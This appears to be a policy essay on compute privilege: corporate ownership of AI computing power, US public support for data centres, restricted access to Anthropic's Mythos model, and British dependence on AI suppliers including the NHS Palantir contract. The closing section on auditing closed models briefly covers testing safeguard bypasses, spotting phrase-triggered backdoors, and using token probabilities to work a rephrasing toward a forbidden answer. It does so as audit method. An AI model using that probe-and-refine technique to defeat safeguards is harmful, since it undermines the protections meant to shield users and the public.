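After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other companies instead of training its own model. Few governments could have done otherwise, because companies own most of the machines that train and run the largest AI models. Governments now help those companies build more computing capacity by providing land, permits and loans. The companies decide who may use their most restricted models, and some government agencies are among the first to get access. Public help and early access are both forms of compute privilege, or preferential treatment over computing power.

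### Who owns the machines

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, owned by the US Department of Energy and located at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 such systems. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to about 15. Joint projects made up the rest. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The real shift may have been larger, because companies disclose less about their machines than public bodies do.

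The leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. At those rates, the gap widens about eightfold over six years. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion.

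Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind was using 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. Most of Anthropic's computing power came from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a government that relies on Claude also relies on those two companies.

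The largest AI data centres now use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts in November, while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch has to infer many of these figures, sometimes from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments also increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, and suggest requiring companies to report their largest systems and their total capacity.

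### Could a government train its own model?

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations to train. The time needed depends on the machine's peak speed and on how much of that speed it achieves in practice. Suppose that a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, a round number chosen for illustration. El Capitan can perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ a second, and Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40 per cent of a machine's peak:

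10²⁶ ÷ (4.4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days

In theory, the US government could train such a model if it gave up its best machine, El Capitan, for two months. But Livermore would have to stop the nuclear weapons simulations it built El Capitan to run, and the final training run is the smaller part of the work. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments. Running finished models for users also took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. El Capitan is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s, and Anthropic was using about 27 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

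Most states own no supercomputer comparable to El Capitan. All the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found in the European Union had the combined computing power of about 50,000 H100 chips, compared with 850,000 in the United States. A government can rent chips, but mostly from the same few companies. To run a frontier model independently, it would also need the model's weights. Even the Pentagon, which had its own copy of Claude, depended on Anthropic for every later version.

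Many governments are trying to catch up. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts more state-backed AI infrastructure projects announced in the first quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2024. But the computing power that the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace holds and a public machine takes three years to build, the industry will be adding about fifteen times as much capacity per quarter when the machine opens as when the government ordered it.

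### Federal land, permits and loans

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to limit the growth of AI computing before chips or money do. The US government can ease that shortage because it owns large sites where companies could build both data centres and power plants. In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 such sites. It then invited proposals for four of them, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. The invitations went out between 9 September and 31 October 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

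Savannah River shows how little the public knows when the government picks a developer. In July 2026, after a competition, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after America's nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. NNSA (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, at first from gas and later from nuclear power. The public is supposed to get extra power for the grid and an arrangement that keeps the data centre's electricity costs off other customers' bills.

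NNSA has not awarded the lease and has promised more information later. Its announcement did not name an AI company or mention rent, computing time for the government or a right to inspect the models that would run on the site. If Amentum builds the data centre and lets it to a model developer, the government will have a contract with Amentum but perhaps none with the developer. Federal safety inspectors could presumably enter the building, but they could not tell what the chips were computing by looking at the hardware.

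The plan for Paducah, Kentucky, is bigger, at $100 billion. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that the campus will stand on the Department of Energy's former uranium enrichment site, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes a gas complex alongside it. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones, or one permanent job for every $167 million invested. The $100 billion is not a subsidy, but this ratio suggests that permanent jobs are a weak reason to offer public land for data centres.

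Companies cannot count on the offer either. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (August 2026) that the Department of Energy was not accepting the proposals it had solicited for Oak Ridge and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio.

A presidential order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directs agencies to speed up permit reviews for large projects, such as those in which a company commits at least $500 million. It also calls for loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives, and presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a federal environmental review. These terms are public. They concern construction and power supply, and do not require companies that benefit to open their models to anyone.

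Public loans can help AI companies indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. Taxpayers should get the money back with interest, and the region gets a large source of low-carbon electricity. But the borrower is Constellation, so any rights the department has as a lender do not extend to the data centres that Microsoft will power.

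### What the Genesis Mission gives each side

Land and loans help companies build, and the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, brings them into government science. President Trump created it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the department to build one platform that combines its supercomputers with commercial cloud services, AI models and federal scientific data, which the order describes as the world's largest such collection.

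Section 5(c) of the order directs the energy secretary to structure partnerships with companies to "maximize public benefit", write standard agreements, and set clear policies on who owns and may sell the resulting inventions. Outside partners must pass vetting and meet strict cybersecurity rules before they can reach federal data or machines. The order does not give the government a matching right to inspect a partner's models or data centres. The secretary must report to the President each year on the scope and results of the partnerships, but the order does not require the secretary to send the report to Congress or publish it.

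In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Palantir. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signatories but not the terms, though it says that products made for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic". If the department holds partners to that, its laboratories should find it easier to change chip suppliers. The memorandums may contain little else of substance, since OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its own as an agreement to explore further work together.

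More is public about the research grants. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* gives the model terms it proposed for a $293 million funding round, though the signed agreements may differ. ("OT" stands for "other transaction", the kind of deal Anthropic had with the Pentagon.)

Commitments to the Genesis Mission grew quickly in 2026. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that private partners had pledged over $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and money. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1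 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

Such gifts are useful to scientists, but a credit is worth less than cash. A company can value its credits at list price, even though serving the extra work may cost it much less, especially on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The recipient can spend the credit only with the donor, and a laboratory that spends two years fitting its software to that company's tools will face the kind of switching cost that worried critics of the one-dollar chatbot licences.

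The department also required large teams applying to the $293 million round to include a private-sector partner. Small teams were exempt, but Wilkinson reports that companies still outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations across the first 278 awards. The rule has a sensible purpose, since much of the expertise and hardware is in industry, but it excluded university groups with large projects and no corporate partner.

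It is also uncertain whether all of the federal money is new. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority, so the mission depends on Congress and on the funding and authority agencies already have. The mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission in an interview with Zhang (2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

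### The case for public support

Public help for AI infrastructure can serve the public even if the owners profit. Data centres in the United States are subject to American courts and regulators, and the Energy Department can insist on physical security at its own sites. A former uranium plant has few competing uses. On-site generation, if the developer builds it, protects households from paying for new power lines and plants. LawAI also says that national laboratory staff who work with advanced models every day could help the government understand and govern AI-enabled science.

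It is unclear how much of this would have happened without public help. Pilz and colleagues cite Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon's to spend more than $100 billion. Companies with budgets that large do not obviously need public loans, but they do need electricity and places to build, which are harder for them to buy. The case for public support is therefore stronger for land and power than for cash, and the government has a stronger bargaining position when it offers them.

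The government could use its position as landlord to ask for computing power. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts supported the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about 920,000 per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 per cent of the planned data centre at Savannah River would equal about 46,000 H100s, slightly more than El Capitan. Newer chips would probably provide more computing power per gigawatt. The lease could reserve such a share for public research and require the tenant to report its total capacity. The government can otherwise get that much computing power only by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on its own machine. The lease would not give it anyone's model weights, and a private company would still operate the building.

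Developers would object that each condition lowers the rent they can pay and may send them to private land, and some would leave. But NNSA chose Amentum through a competition, and a competition lets the government find out what bidders will accept.

### Who could use Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and exploit them without human help. The company considered it too dangerous for general release, and instead let about 50 organisations use it on their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* says these organisations included operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Britain had access through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced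 models.

Different users can do different things with the same access. An infrastructure operator can search its own software for flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them. The AI Security Institute can learn how capable the model is and warn ministers. The NSA helps to protect American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Public sources don't show how the agency has divided its use of the model between the two.

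Anthropic then proposed to give Mythos access to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120. Later in April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the story to the Wall Street Journal and to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. The administration feared misuse, and reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organisations without making the model slower or less available for government users.

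Anthropic denied this. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations. But according to The Decoder, officials including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and would have to wait for its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom to provide more.

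Epoch AI's later estimates partly support the officials. At the end of 2025, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI, and probably less than Google DeepMind, though Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic was higher than those for Meta's and Musk's AI laboratories. But 1.19 million H100s is a great deal of computing power, and whether 70 more customers would strain it depends on how heavily they use the model and what else Anthropic runs on the same chips. A company can also reserve capacity for one customer and make the others wait. Outsiders do not have the usage figures needed to settle this, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to deny a shortage.

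The security objection is easier to assess. On the day Anthropic announced the limited release, a small group of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission. Each additional organisation adds accounts and staff to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking access in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39 per cent for 50 organisations and 70 per cent for 120.

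None of these three news reports names a law under which the White House could forbid the expansion. Anthropic was a private company choosing its own customers, but it had good reason to listen because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk and hoped to win back government business. An informal objection like this leaves no published decision or criteria, and nothing for a rejected company to appeal. The 70 companies had no formal role in the decision, although they had a direct interest in the outcome.

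### The defence of a restricted release

A model that finds software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group first, which gave that group time to repair important software before similar tools became common. The Next Web reports that in tests, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. People who have never heard of Glasswing also benefit when a browser maker fixes one of these flaws and sends out an update.

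That benefit depends on the software being shared. A repaired browser does not protect a water company's custom control software, and if the company has no access to Mythos, probably nobody will search that code with a tool as strong. Foreign operators, smaller hospitals and volunteer software projects may be in the same position. A wider release would have been valuable to them, and each month of delay leaves them less time before attackers have a comparable model. Axios reports that American agencies were already testing other companies' most advanced cybersecurity models alongside Mythos, so Anthropic could not expect its lead to last.

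About 50 organisations kept their access and the White House objected to one expansion, so the published evidence does not go as far as The Next Web's suggestion that the US government "apparently sought to monopolise" these capabilities. But the compute argument is troubling even in its mild form. Officials can cite public safety to defend a limit on who may hold a dangerous tool, but a limit that protects the speed of the government's own service deserves a separate justification, because it may leave a hospital or a power company with unrepaired flaws.

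### A government that is both customer and overseer

A government has strong reasons to accept priority access when a company offers it. Early access lets its specialists repair public systems and learn what a model can do by using it, instead of relying on the provider's documents. A government that waited for general release would know less about the technology when it defended against attackers and regulated companies.

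The problem is that the government then needs the company to do well. The FedRAMP reviewers approved Microsoft's cloud largely because agencies already depended on it. With Mythos, dependence began to influence the government within weeks. Axios reported that by late April, two months after the President's order against Anthropic, the White House was moving towards bringing the company back because its best models were "too powerful to ignore". It also reported that officials were considering an executive action that would offer a way around the Pentagon's designation. Tillipman told Axios that other agencies seek such exceptions because they do not want to be bound by the Pentagon's failed negotiation.

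The pressure may have led to a better policy here, since agencies needed the model and a federal judge later cancelled one of the Pentagon's two designations. But the same pressure would work just as well for a company that deserved punishment. If investigators found a serious safety failure at a provider whose model the NSA used every day, any order to suspend the model would harm national security, and the officials best able to describe that harm would be the model's users.

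Public help for AI companies and priority access for governments can also reinforce each other. A government worried about having to wait for access to a model has a reason to want more data centres, and it decides on the land, permits and loans they need. Residents who object to a gas plant beside a new data centre would then be arguing with an authority that expects to use some of the centre's computing power. There is no evidence that this influenced the decisions at Savannah River or Paducah, but there is a risk when the same administration both approves data centres and uses them.

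In many industries, governments buy from companies they also regulate. An air force, for example, can order aircraft from a manufacturer whose airliners are certified by a civilian regulator. This works best when the regulator is independent of the buyer and has its own evidence. For AI, the evidence tends to stay with the buyer. The NSA's findings about Mythos are likely to be classified, so a civilian regulator or an ordinary member of Congress may never see them. The AI Security Institute is better placed to inform the public, because its main job is testing models and it does not run operations that depend on them.

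Reserved capacity needs its own rules, and electricity rationing offers a precedent. Britain publishes an emergency code that explains how it would ration power in a severe shortage and which kinds of essential site can apply for protection from planned cuts. Hospital managers can use it to prepare. A similar code for scarce AI models could state which public and private users get access first and who decides, without revealing how they use them.

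## British government and the NHS: tools, suppliers and missing records

The British government has no list of the AI systems that public bodies depend on, which a rationing code for AI would have to begin with. Some departments can count their own tools. In November 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of central government, said in response to a freedom-of-information request that ten of its eleven AI tools rely on models from American companies. It withheld its plans for what to do if it lost access to those models.

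Officials can have good reasons to keep such plans secret, since an attacker could learn from a plan which services would fail first, and a supplier could learn which ones the department cannot do without. But when plans are secret, Parliament and the public cannot tell whether they have been tested. The count is also only a rough measure of dependence, because one tool may serve thousands of officials and another only a small team.

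Governments can lose access to a model at short notice. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited that order and later limits on OpenAI's latest models. It warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports. The order does not prove that any of the Cabinet Office's ten tools was in danger, because a tool built on an older model may keep working when a newer one is withdrawn. But a department that relied on a suspended model and had no alternative ready would have had to wait for the US government to lift the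 order.

### No central count of AI tools

In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. Ian Murray, a minister at DSIT, replied that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" for counting them, but said that work under the government's AI action plan was improving the reporting. Asked separately whether DSIT kept or planned a register of AI systems, he pointed to a central repository on GOV.UK, to which departments are still adding descriptions of certain algorithmic tools. These answers appear in *Government Departments* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

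Ministers therefore had no complete list of the AI systems in use when the American order came in June, and would have had to ask each department what it was running. Britain's financial regulators, by contrast, survey the firms they supervise about their use of AI.

### The transparency standard

Records in the repository follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a common template for public bodies. Each record must explain how the tool contributes to decisions, how people oversee it, how it works technically and what risks the body has assessed. Suppliers must provide enough information to complete the record, but commercially sensitive material can be exempt, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

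The standard has been mandatory for government departments since February 2024. It also applies to arm's-length bodies, public organisations that work at some distance from ministers, but only if they deliver public services or deal directly with the public. The standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. A department could reasonably argue that an assistant for drafting internal emails does neither, even if every official uses it.

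By late November 2025, public bodies had published just over 36 records. There is no count of the tools that should have a record, so these could cover most of them or only a small fraction.

ATRS is government policy and has no legal force. According to Murray, the government enforces it mainly through its controls on digital spending. Before a team receives money for a tool within the standard's scope, it must commit to publishing a record. This is a sensible place for a check because few teams can ignore the people who release their funds. But a team can still publish late, and a tool that needs no new money, such as a free trial, doesn't go through the check.

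A department can publish only the information it holds, so even a complete record leaves the supplier's model closed, as DBT's record on Redbox did. The exemption for commercial sensitivity is reasonable where disclosure would help a competitor, but usually only the supplier knows what it has left out.

### Agreements that are not purchases

Some of the government's closest dealings with AI companies do not go through the spending controls. Britain has signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in which each side records what it intends to do. Digital Watch's *UK partners with DeepMind to boost AI innovation* describes the agreement with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as "non-legally binding". Under it, DeepMind may lend engineers to the government and develop tools for public services. The two sides will also explore a "Gemini for Government" system to take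 over routine work, according to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*, and British scientists will get access to several of DeepMind's research models.

OpenAI's agreement with the British government dates from July 2025. It covers joint research on AI security, possible investment in British data centres and the use of AI in services such as education (Horton, 2025, *OpenAI to develop AI-based public services*). Google's cloud business signed a deal with the government in the same month. A partnership with Anthropic followed in January 2026 (Horton, 2026, *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships*).

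The memorandums are not purchases, so procurement rules do not apply to them. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) records ministers' description of the open tender for the NHS data platform, in which any supplier could offer a solution, several assessors scored the bids against set criteria, and officials assessed value for money. For the memorandums, no rival could bid and nobody had to compare DeepMind's offer with others, so no losing bidder can challenge them in court, as one could after a tender. A memorandum also involves no budget request, so it does not trigger a commitment to publish an ATRS record.

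If a department later bought Gemini for Government, the ordinary rules would apply, but by then Google's engineers might have spent a year learning the department's data and working practices. A competitor would know only what was in the tender documents. The one-dollar licences in the United States carried a similar risk, although those at least were contracts with a price and an end date.

The government's reasons for the agreements are mostly practical. TechRadar's *OpenAI signs wide-ranging deal with the UK government* quotes it on "fixing the NHS" and economic growth, and the government presented the DeepMind agreement as a way to make public services more efficient. Ministers also argue that they have little choice of supplier for now. Westminster Brief's *Civil Service* reports a House of Lords exchange in which the government, apparently represented by the science minister Lord Vallance,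 said that many large language models come from American companies and "those are the ones that are available at the moment". It added that a new sovereign AI unit would spend £500 million to stimulate British companies.

A non-binding agreement also has advantages for the state. The government commits no money and can withdraw if the tools disappoint. Good relations with the companies help the AI Security Institute, which needs access to their models to test them. But the agreement does not bind the company either. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, warns of "access without enforcement power", in which departments use AI on terms that a foreign supplier can revise without British consent.

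In another programme from January 2026, Meta gave $1 million for AI specialists to spend a year inside government, placed by the Alan Turing Institute. They are building tools to help councils decide which roads to repair first and to support defence staff who work offline. The law firm CMS reports that the government will own everything they develop and that the code will be open source, so departments can run, inspect and change it. This is also a gift from an American AI company, and a small one, but the government will still have the code if Meta stops funding the programme.

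### The NHS contract with Palantir

Palantir is the named supplier of the Federated Data Platform (FDP) used by the NHS in England. It has a signed contract, and Parliament often debates the platform. Even so, the government has struggled to establish who can see the data in the FDP and what benefits it brings.

The FDP connects data that NHS organisations hold in different places and formats, which helps staff with tasks such as scheduling appointments and estimating demand. It is a data platform, not an AI model, but it raises the same questions because Palantir, which also owns the Pentagon's Maven platform, keeps the underlying software closed. Palantir began working for the NHS during the pandemic, on a Covid-19 data store. Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes the company's role, challenged that arrangement in court, and the government conceded the case in 2021.

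NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform (FDP) contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC and two smaller partners. The contract started in March 2024 with a three-year commitment and options to extend, according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Powell, 2026). Most accounts value it at up to £330 million over seven years. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley put it at nearly £500 million. The NHS had spent less than either figure by then, since the first is a ceiling and the contract had run for only two years.

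The health department first published the contract with most of its pages blanked out. According to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), the group's legal action forced ministers to reveal more. The group campaigns against the contract, so its account is partisan, but the sequence shows that to see the terms of a major public contract, outsiders had to know it existed, have a legal right to ask for it and find the money to go to court.

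### Who can open patient records

In June 2026 a health minister, Preet Kaur Gill, apologised to MPs because NHS England had given the National Data Guardian incorrect information about access to the platform. The guardian is an independent adviser on the confidentiality of patients' data. Gill called the mistake a documentation error that had not affected the platform's access controls or safeguards, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). Press reports had suggested that Palantir's contractors could have broad access to records that identify patients.

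Gill's explanation may well be right, because access controls are settings in the software and a wrong description on paper does not change them. But the guardian, an independent official, relies on the written description and cannot correct errors in it without seeing the settings or a log of who opened which records. The US Justice Department had a comparable problem with GCC High, whose security plan did not mention Microsoft's engineers abroad.

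The science committee asked the government to state what access Palantir had, which law allowed it, who had authorised it and when, and whether the information commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had been consulted. In October the government gave more detail about which engineers can reach the data and said it had updated the privacy notices. According to Good Law Project, more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research over privacy concerns by September. If so, doubts about a supplier have deprived researchers of data unrelated to scheduling appointments.

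### The evidence on benefits

NHS England regularly publishes figures on how many trusts (NHS organisations that run hospitals or other services) use the platform and what they gain from it. In February 2026 ministers said the programme was on track to support 85 per cent of trusts by March, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Trusts* (2026). Good Law Project says freedom-of-information requests later showed that 29 trusts that had supposedly benefited from the system had not used it at all. It also says that on 16 November another health minister, James Frith, repeated in the Commons a figure that the Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent watchdog, had judged misleading.

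The main argument is about how many operations trusts perform. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that Foxglove's challenges to the official claims include its finding that a third of trusts using the platform's tools performed fewer operations than before they adopted them. Foxglove also says the NHS has admitted that its published data do not support those claims.

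Neither side can settle the matter by comparing a hospital's output before and after it adopts the platform. In an invented example, a hospital performs 1,000 operations a month before adoption and 1,050 afterwards, which suggests that the software added 50. But if a similar hospital without the platform went from 1,000 to 1,040 over the same months, because both had hired more surgeons or had fewer strikes, only about 10 of the 50 could be due to the platform. The same reasoning weakens Foxglove's figure, since a trust that lost an operating theatre to building work would perform fewer operations whatever software it used.

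Imperial College London is leading an independent review that could make such comparisons properly. Its final report is due in 2029, the year the contract is now set to end.

Staff have also complained. In July a press investigation quoted descriptions of the software as "slow and clunky", though such remarks don't show how many users dislike it. Particle News' *UK MPs find Palantir an unacceptable weakness in public sector* reports that Louis Mosley, Palantir's British head, answered critics in a radio interview by saying that the company had won the contract in competition and that cancelling it now could disrupt patient care. The argument about disruption is serious, but it is strongest when a product has become hard to replace, so it also supports the critics who say the NHS is locked in.

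### What MPs concluded about lock-in

On 3 June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government. The committee named Palantir, Microsoft and AWS among a few large suppliers on which the public sector depends, and judged that the government "appears to be worryingly comfortable with this". It treated Palantir as the most worrying example. UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the committee's announcement, calls the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and says other firms could supply similar software.

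The committee had plenty of evidence that government cloud spending is concentrated among a few suppliers. The Next Web (2026) cites an analysis by the trade publication Computer Weekly, which found that 95 per cent of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24. Those companies and their resellers received £9.9 billion. In March 2026 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, awarded AWS, the only bidder, a ten-year contract worth £472 million. A supplier that knows it has no rival has little reason to accept inspection rights or terms that let the customer leave cheaply.

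Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* sets out the recommendations. The committee wanted ministers to:

- use a break clause in February 2027 to leave the Palantir contract, and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026
- adopt a strategy against lock-in, with targets for a wider range of suppliers
- publish each cloud contract's value, licensing terms and break clauses on a dashboard
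- define "technology sovereignty" and support British alternatives
- require public bodies to prefer open-source software
- explain how they would protect citizens' data if Washington used the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when they store it abroad

These measures address two problems. Buying from a British company reduces the risk that a foreign government will cut off a service or demand its data. It does not by itself reduce lock-in, because the NHS could become just as dependent on a British firm's proprietary software. Open standards help with lock-in whatever the supplier's nationality. The two aims can conflict, because the committee's preference for British ownership could leave public bodies with fewer bidders and therefore less bargaining power. The committee also suggests that the NHS might build a replacement itself,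 but its report cites the NHS's National Programme for IT and the care.data scheme as public projects that overspent or under-delivered.

Committees of MPs cannot compel the government to follow their recommendations. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) summarised the government's response on 22 October. The government accepted the call for a strategy against lock-in and promised more use of open standards. It made no commitment on the Palantir break clause and ruled nothing out. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, but the government said its financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for each department's spending on digital projects.

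### Leaving by 2029

In June the government announced a full review of the Palantir contract, as BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reported. In July the Commons health committee joined the calls to end it and asked ministers to find an alternative by the spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*. On 16 November Frith said that the contract will continue past the break point and end in March 2029. He called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" and said that the NHS must avoid over-dependence on one supplier. If the NHS spent the £330 million evenly over seven years, two years would cost about £94 million.

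The price of leaving is harder to estimate because it depends on what the NHS could take with it. The NHS controls the patient data and can move them if it can export them in a usable form. Palantir would keep its underlying software. The links to each hospital's own systems and the applications that staff use every day fall between the two. Engineers must rebuild and retest any application that runs only on Palantir's platform, even if the NHS owns the rights to it. Trusts must then retrain their staff and probably run the old and new systems side by side for a while, since a scheduling error can make a patient miss an operation. A costed exit plan would let MPs compare the price of leaving with the price of staying.

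The timetable for the move is tight. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. A tender that started on 1 July 2027 would finish in early January 2029, leaving the winner three months to take over before Palantir's contract ends. One that started after September would finish after the contract had ended. The original deal allowed up to seven years, so any delay would make another extension the easiest solution.

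Trusts are under pressure to adopt the platform. Ministers said in January 2026 that it "has not been formally mandated", though national planning guidance supports it, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) shows that in April they expected every provider and local planning board to join and start using its core products by 2028/29. That financial year and the contract both end in March 2029. Unless ministers change the guidance, some trusts will train their staff on Palantir's tools just as the NHS prepares to replace them, and each of these trusts will add to the cost of the move.

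Palantir could still supply the NHS after its contract ends. Frith did not say whether the company may bid for the next one. The new tender will emphasise open standards and give British technology more opportunity, but foreign firms can compete. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain. According to Hegarty, Palantir's chief lobbyist also emailed MPs about using the two years to improve the company's position for future contracts. A ban might be hard to justify if Palantir's product proved to be the best, and it would exclude the bidder that knows the work. For the competition to be fair, the NHS would need to give every bidder the details Palantir already has about existing links and applications.

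### Two failures with different remedies

The government's missing records and its suppliers' closed systems need separate remedies. Ministers could fix the records themselves, without requiring suppliers to reveal how their models work. For each AI tool, a useful register would list the model and its version, the company that controls it, the cloud it runs on, the date the contract ends and what staff would do if the tool became unavailable. With this register, officials could have seen within hours which services the American order in June affected. The government could publish most entries and share sensitive ones, such as those for defence, only with a parliamentary committee.

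However, the National Data Guardian could not have learned from a register who could open patient records on Palantir's platform. To find out, the NHS needs access to the logs and settings, and an independent official needs the right to check them. The NHS can demand both in the 2027 tender, while suppliers are still competing. The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, had recommended a framework to guide other departments in buying AI. It was due in January 2026, but officials then moved the date to September, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Departments that bought AI in the meantime had to work out for themselves what to ask for.

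## Testing a closed model: what governments and outside evaluators can establish

A department should base its requests to a supplier on the claims it wants to check. An official with only a login can find out whether a model answers questions about housing benefit correctly, but not whether those questions were in its training data or whether somebody trained it to behave differently when a certain phrase appears.

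### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluators' access into several kinds and lists the techniques each permits. With black-box access, which DBT had to Claude, an evaluator can measure accuracy on a set of questions, compare how the model treats men and women whose cases are otherwise identical, and test whether known tricks get past the safeguards. The evaluator cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it.

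Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose rephrasing a request raises the probability of a forbidden answer from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A black-box tester sees two refusals, while a grey-box tester knows that the second phrasing is closer to success and keeps working on it. She can check how close a safeguard is to failing as well as whether it has failed.

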